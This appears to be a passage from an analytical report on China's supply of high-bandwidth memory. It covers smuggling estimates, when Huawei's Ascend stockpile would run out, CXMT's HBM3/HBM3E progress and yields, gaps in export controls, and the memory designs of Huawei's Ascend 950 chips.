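Wang's technical claim about desoldering now looks too strong. In November 2026 The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar trade in newer memory. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, summarises its account of workshops that remove Samsung and SK hynix stacks from decoy processors and ruin many of them. The Information's report relies on anonymous smugglers, customers and dealers, and TechRadar notes that it gives no shipment volumes, seizures, failure rates or company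 names. It therefore does not contradict Faraday's denial.

Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled memory from the revenue figures. It treated CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue above a baseline as smuggling revenue, assumed a price of $15 per GB, and attributed 80 percent of the resulting memory to Huawei. By this method, smuggled memory met enough of Huawei's needs in 2025 to leave about 150,000 chips' worth of the stockpile for 2026. Epoch added these to its estimate of 280,000, for a total of 430,000 910Cs.

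Epoch rightly calls the estimate "highly speculative". The method assumes that all the extra revenue came from smuggling, which is the point in dispute. If CoAsia sold the stacks to Faraday, which then resold them, adding both companies' extra revenue would count the same memory twice unless Epoch corrected for it. Epoch also assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E, whereas SemiAnalysis identified them as HBM2E. The difference matters because a 910C designed for HBM2E probably could not use the newer types without changes.

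Epoch's price of $15 per GB is easier to check, at least for 2025. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack cost about $4,000 by November 2026, up from "several hundred dollars" a year earlier. Epoch's price is consistent with the earlier figure, since a stack of 24 to 36 GB would cost $360 to $540. The later figure is more than $100 per GB, and applying Epoch's price to sales at that rate would overstate the amount of memory at least sevenfold. However, the broker's street price includes the smugglers' markup, which a distributor's revenue would not.

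### When the stockpile ran out

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. Both start from 13 million stacks and estimate Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 Ascend chips.

Epoch and SemiAnalysis seem to differ mainly over 2024. Epoch subtracts the memory in 910,000 chips, of which only about 110,000 can date from 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, mostly 910Bs. If all of those used memory from the 13 million stacks, then on SemiAnalysis's production figures and Epoch's packaging yield, Huawei had used about 9.8 million stacks of its 10.4 million share by the end of 2025. The rest would be enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs, so the stockpile was nearly gone when SemiAnalysis expected. If Huawei made most of its 2024 chips with memory it bought earlier,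 outside the 13 million, Epoch's later date is more plausible.

Both dates would be too early if Huawei made fewer chips in 2025 than either organisation thinks. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg it would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Using the implied 2025 figure of about 300,000 in Epoch's calculation, instead of 610,000, leaves memory for 590,000 more 910Cs, about as many as Huawei planned to make in 2026. This may be a coincidence, or Huawei may have planned its last big year of 910Cs around the memory it had left.

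Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out there by late August 2026. Sales that continued into 2026 fit Epoch's date somewhat better than SemiAnalysis's, although Huawei could have been selling chips it had made the year before. The sellout does not establish that Huawei had run out of memory, because high demand or a shortage of another part could also explain it.

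The Information reported in November 2026 that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This is stronger evidence of a shortage, because Huawei probably wouldn't do that if it had plenty of suitable stacks. But leftover HBM2E would be of little use for this chip. Even the earlier 950DT needs memory of at least the HBM3 class, according to Epoch AI, so Huawei could still have had some old stacks in November 2026 and been short of the kind it needed.

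## China's own HBM: what CXMT has made and what is forecast

With little foreign HBM2E left, Huawei needs a Chinese supplier. The main candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM. It earned 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest producer, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Almost all of that revenue came from ordinary memory for phones, computers and servers.

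### CXMT's record

News reports about CXMT's HBM often don't distinguish samples from production. Samples are a few stacks that a chip designer tests. In small-scale or "risk" production, a factory makes more stacks before anyone has finished qualifying the design. Only volume production makes enough stacks for hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

By May 2024 CXMT had worked with the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics on HBM samples and was showing them to potential customers, according to Reuters reporting summarised in TrendForce's *Progress Made in Chinese Consortium's Development of HBM* (2024). That August, Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT had begun mass production of HBM2, about two years earlier than expected. TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* (2024) repeated the news but added "if confirmed" and noted that the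 yield was uncertain. Late in 2024 TechPowerUp still described CXMT's HBM2 as in development, with customers sampling it, so the August report was probably premature or described a small production run.

CXMT probably never made HBM2E in volume. Reports mention its HBM2 and HBM3 but not HBM2E, and the company's accounts suggest that any HBM2E business was small. According to Wang, Xie and Patel's SemiAnalysis article *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026), about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue came from DDR and LPDDR, the standard types of memory for computers and phones. Total revenue was about $8.6 billion, so everything else brought in about $86 million. HBM2E was probably only a small part of that, but even if it was all of it, at $240 a stack (Epoch AI's price of $15 per GB), CXMT would have sold only about 360,000 stacks, enough for 45,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

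Another Chinese company, JHICC, was working on HBM2-generation memory in January 2026, but TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described the memory as being in the early stages of verification. So Huawei had no Chinese replacement for the memory in the 910C.

CXMT sent HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025, Wccftech reported. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that the company aimed to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and to open a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2025, though analysts were cautious about its progress. Mujtaba later reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that HBM3 had been delayed to the second half of 2026. In June Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-high HBM3 reliably. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers would want by 2027.

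In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* added that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing it and could use it in commercial products as early as 2027. None of the three companies had confirmed this, according to The Investor.

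Reuters published the first yield figures on 28 October. Two people familiar with the matter said only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. One of them said limited production would begin within two months, and one said that in tests the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT did not respond to Reuters.

The August and October reports seem to disagree about whether production had started, but both could be right if CXMT was making trial stacks in August and planned to start making stacks for sale by the end of the year. According to Downing, CXMT was not yet in volume production in late November.

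### Why stacking lowers yield

A stack is only good if every layer works and every bond between the layers holds. Suppose a factory adds eight DRAM dies one at a time, and each step succeeds 95 percent of the time. The share of stacks that survive all eight steps is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so a third of them fail. Taller stacks do worse at the same success rate:

| Success rate per step | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
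|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |

These failures are expensive because a bad bond at the eighth step can ruin the seven good dies below it. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual causes are cracked or warped thin dies, heat stress in the layers, and defective bonds.

In their model of CXMT's eight-high HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of the DRAM dies pass testing and that 70 percent of the stacks made from them work, for an overall yield of about 25 percent (0.35 × 0.70). At such rates, CXMT must test the dies before stacking them. Otherwise, only about one stack in 4,400 would have eight good dies (0.35⁸).

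Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle for CXMT, but in their model the company loses more of its output at the die stage. They explain that HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter specifications.

The model's 25 percent is in the middle of the range Reuters reported, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The model is for HBM3, and Wang and colleagues expected HBM3E to be harder. Reuters also doesn't make clear whether its range covers the dies, the finished stacks or both. If it covers only the dies, and 70 percent of stacks then work, the overall yield would be 14 to 21 percent.

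With a 25 percent yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same number of stacks from dies of the same size. Each wafer it uses for HBM could instead provide more than three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM, at a higher profit margin, according to Wang and colleagues. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, CXMT planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) and did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to expand its HBM capacity, because they assume the Chinese government will push it to.

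### The tools CXMT can still buy

US controls cover some of the machines for making HBM, but not all of them. The most important gap is in the tools for etching TSVs, the vertical connections between layers. These tools cut thousands of deep, narrow holes through each die, and a maker cannot produce HBM without them. An appendix to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei lists which steps the controls cover:

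| Step | What the tool does | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| TSV etching | Cuts the holes | Lam Research's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| TSV filling | Lines the holes and fills them with copper | Yes |
| Thinning | Grinds wafers down to tens of microns | To a limited extent |
| Dicing | Cuts thinned wafers into dies | No |
| Temporary bonding | Holds thin wafers on a carrier | No |
| Inspection | Finds defects and misaligned layers | No |

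Lam is American and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The US usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers because their governments have their own export controls, but those governments often match US controls months later or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues. In September 2025 they wrote that CXMT could still buy leading-edge TSV equipment from Japan. The US also restricts advanced bonding machines for HBM3, such as those from the Korean company Hanmi, but Patel and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle because older machines can do the work, though more slowly.

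CXMT also stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected the US to put it on the Entity List, but it was still off the list in September 2025. Reuters and Epoch AI discuss the effect of export controls on CXMT in 2026 without mentioning a listing, so it was probably still off the list late that year. While off the list, CXMT can buy many uncontrolled American goods without a licence. CXMT was on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies in August 2026, according to Borecraft's *Asia supply chain digest* (2026), an AI-generated newsletter. That list affects US government purchasing and is not an export control.

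Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Chinese toolmakers, including Naura and Maxwell, are developing their own machines for assembling HBM. Controls on DRAM-making equipment may matter more to CXMT than controls on stacking tools. Reuters reports that US controls block CXMT's access to some of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and Wang and colleagues suspect that equipment limits are one reason for its low die yields.

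### How Huawei designed around the shortage

Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and the 950DT is for decode.

The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, the same as the 910C, but half the bandwidth, at 1.6 TB/s. Reading the 70 GB model from the earlier example would take it 44 milliseconds, compared with 22 for the 910C. Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0. Epoch AI thinks it is something closer to LPDDR, which CXMT already makes in large quantities, rather than HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The chip was also in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM. Epoch acknowledges that CXMT may instead have designed a special type of memory for Huawei, which a teardown could settle.

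The 950DT has 144 GB of memory that Huawei calls HiZQ 2.0, or 96 GB in a smaller version. Both versions have a bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Huawei's documentation describes four stacks, according to Epoch, which means 1,000 GB/s per stack, well above the 819 GB/s of standard HBM3. The stacks must be as fast as HBM3E or have a non-standard design. CXMT's HBM3E might be too slow, if Reuters' source is right that it performs more like HBM3. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to reach the required speed with a custom design that doesn't follow JEDEC's standards.

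Huawei has not said who makes this memory. Downing reported in November 2026 that the company was shipping its own HBM "without a named source". The maker could be CXMT or the smaller Chinese manufacturer XMC, but Huawei could also be putting its own name on foreign memory.

### Forecasts for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. Two million stacks would cover 250,000 chips only if Huawei got every stack and lost none in packaging, and 300,000 chips would take 2.4 million stacks. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026.

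Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is 1.5 million Ascends:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | Reported Huawei plan |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | Estimated purchases minus estimated use |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | Model of wafers and yields |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Suspicious revenue of two distributors |

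The total matches the 1.5 million that Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch cites. This match gives some support for the total, but not for Epoch's breakdown of it.

Epoch bases its estimate for domestic HBM on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity, which show HBM growing from about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. It also assumes that CXMT reaches each capacity figure only at the end of the year, and applies its five-month lag between wafer and finished chip. Without these two timing assumptions, the model would give about 960,000 950DTs instead of 240,000.

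Epoch's estimate implies much less Chinese HBM than SemiAnalysis had expected. The 240,000 950DTs would contain 960,000 stacks, at four each. If the memory is divided among companies as Epoch assumes, about 1.1 million of CXMT's stacks would end up in working chips from Huawei and other companies. If one package in five fails, CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks.

Even 240,000 now looks too high. With a five-month lag, a chip finished in December contains memory from wafers started by July. In June CXMT was still struggling with HBM3, and in October it was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. Unless CXMT was already making a custom product for Huawei in large quantities, many of those 950DTs will not be ready until 2027.

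Events have overtaken much of the 2025 forecast:

- CXMT almost certainly won't make 2 million stacks in 2026, since it had not reached volume production by late November.
- The conversion into 910Cs is out of date. CXMT moved on to HBM3 and HBM3E, which the 910C probably can't use without changes. The 950DT needs half as many stacks, so 2 million would be enough for 500,000 of them before packaging losses.
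- Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Huawei built a chip around it anyway, and on Epoch's figures that chip makes up half of its 2026 output.

Their central claim, that HBM would limit Huawei's output, has held up better. Epoch's total includes only 750,000 chips with HBM, slightly fewer than the 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025. They also thought CXMT could probably make HBM3E in 2026, and it did, though only in small quantities.

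### Do the controls hold China back or push it forward?

SemiAnalysis argues that the controls keep Huawei's output far below what its supply of logic dies would allow. It expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but no memory would be available for many of those dies. For 2026, it estimated that Huawei would make 300,000 910Cs with the controls in place, and could make more than 5 million if every die could be paired with HBM.

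The 5 million figure overstates the effect of the controls. That many 910Cs would need 40 million stacks, three times the stockpile that SemiAnalysis thinks China built before the deadline. HBM is scarce everywhere in 2026, and Epoch notes that even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is planning for less memory per chip. Without the controls, Huawei would have had to compete for that limited supply.

The behaviour of Chinese buyers and officials is better evidence that the controls matter. Beijing sought looser HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues. Reuters' sources say Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose, though the worldwide shortage probably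 explains part of the increase.

Others argue that the controls speed up China's own industry. A news summary from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) says US controls have intensified China's drive to build its own chipmaking machines, and mentions mandates for Chinese technology companies to buy domestic memory. The best evidence for this view is that CXMT is preparing to sell HBM3E that few customers would want if they could freely buy from SK hynix. CXMT's version is slower than SK hynix's, and one of Reuters' sources expects it to cost more than foreign equivalents. The controls therefore give CXMT buyers while it learns to make a difficult product. Its ordinary DRAM has also continued to advance. In September 2026 it announced mass production on its fifth-generation manufacturing process, though the products it showed were for phones (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation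 memory-chip platform enters mass production*).

Patel and colleagues reply that China wanted to make its own chips before the US controls existed and would continue even if it could buy foreign ones. CXMT was showing HBM samples to customers seven months before the December 2024 rule, which partly supports their argument. But the US had already restricted AI chips in 2022, so CXMT could have developed the samples in response to earlier controls.

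CXMT's profits come mainly from rising memory prices, not from the HBM controls. Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) attributes CXMT's gross margin, which reached 85 percent in 2026, to those prices. In the first quarter its shipments grew by only 11 percent while its prices rose by about 57 percent, according to Wang and colleagues. These profits can pay for HBM development, but they also give CXMT a reason to keep making ordinary DRAM. TrendForce lists requirements to use domestic suppliers, part of China's push for self-sufficiency, among the reasons for CXMT's HBM delays.

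The controls reduce the memory that Huawei can get now. They may also boost CXMT, but any boost will take years to show up in finished chips. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. How much of the growth in Chinese supply is due to the controls depends on how much HBM capacity CXMT would have built anyway, and neither side has estimated that. The evidence that the controls limit Huawei in 2026 is considerably stronger than the evidence that they will leave it with more memory later.
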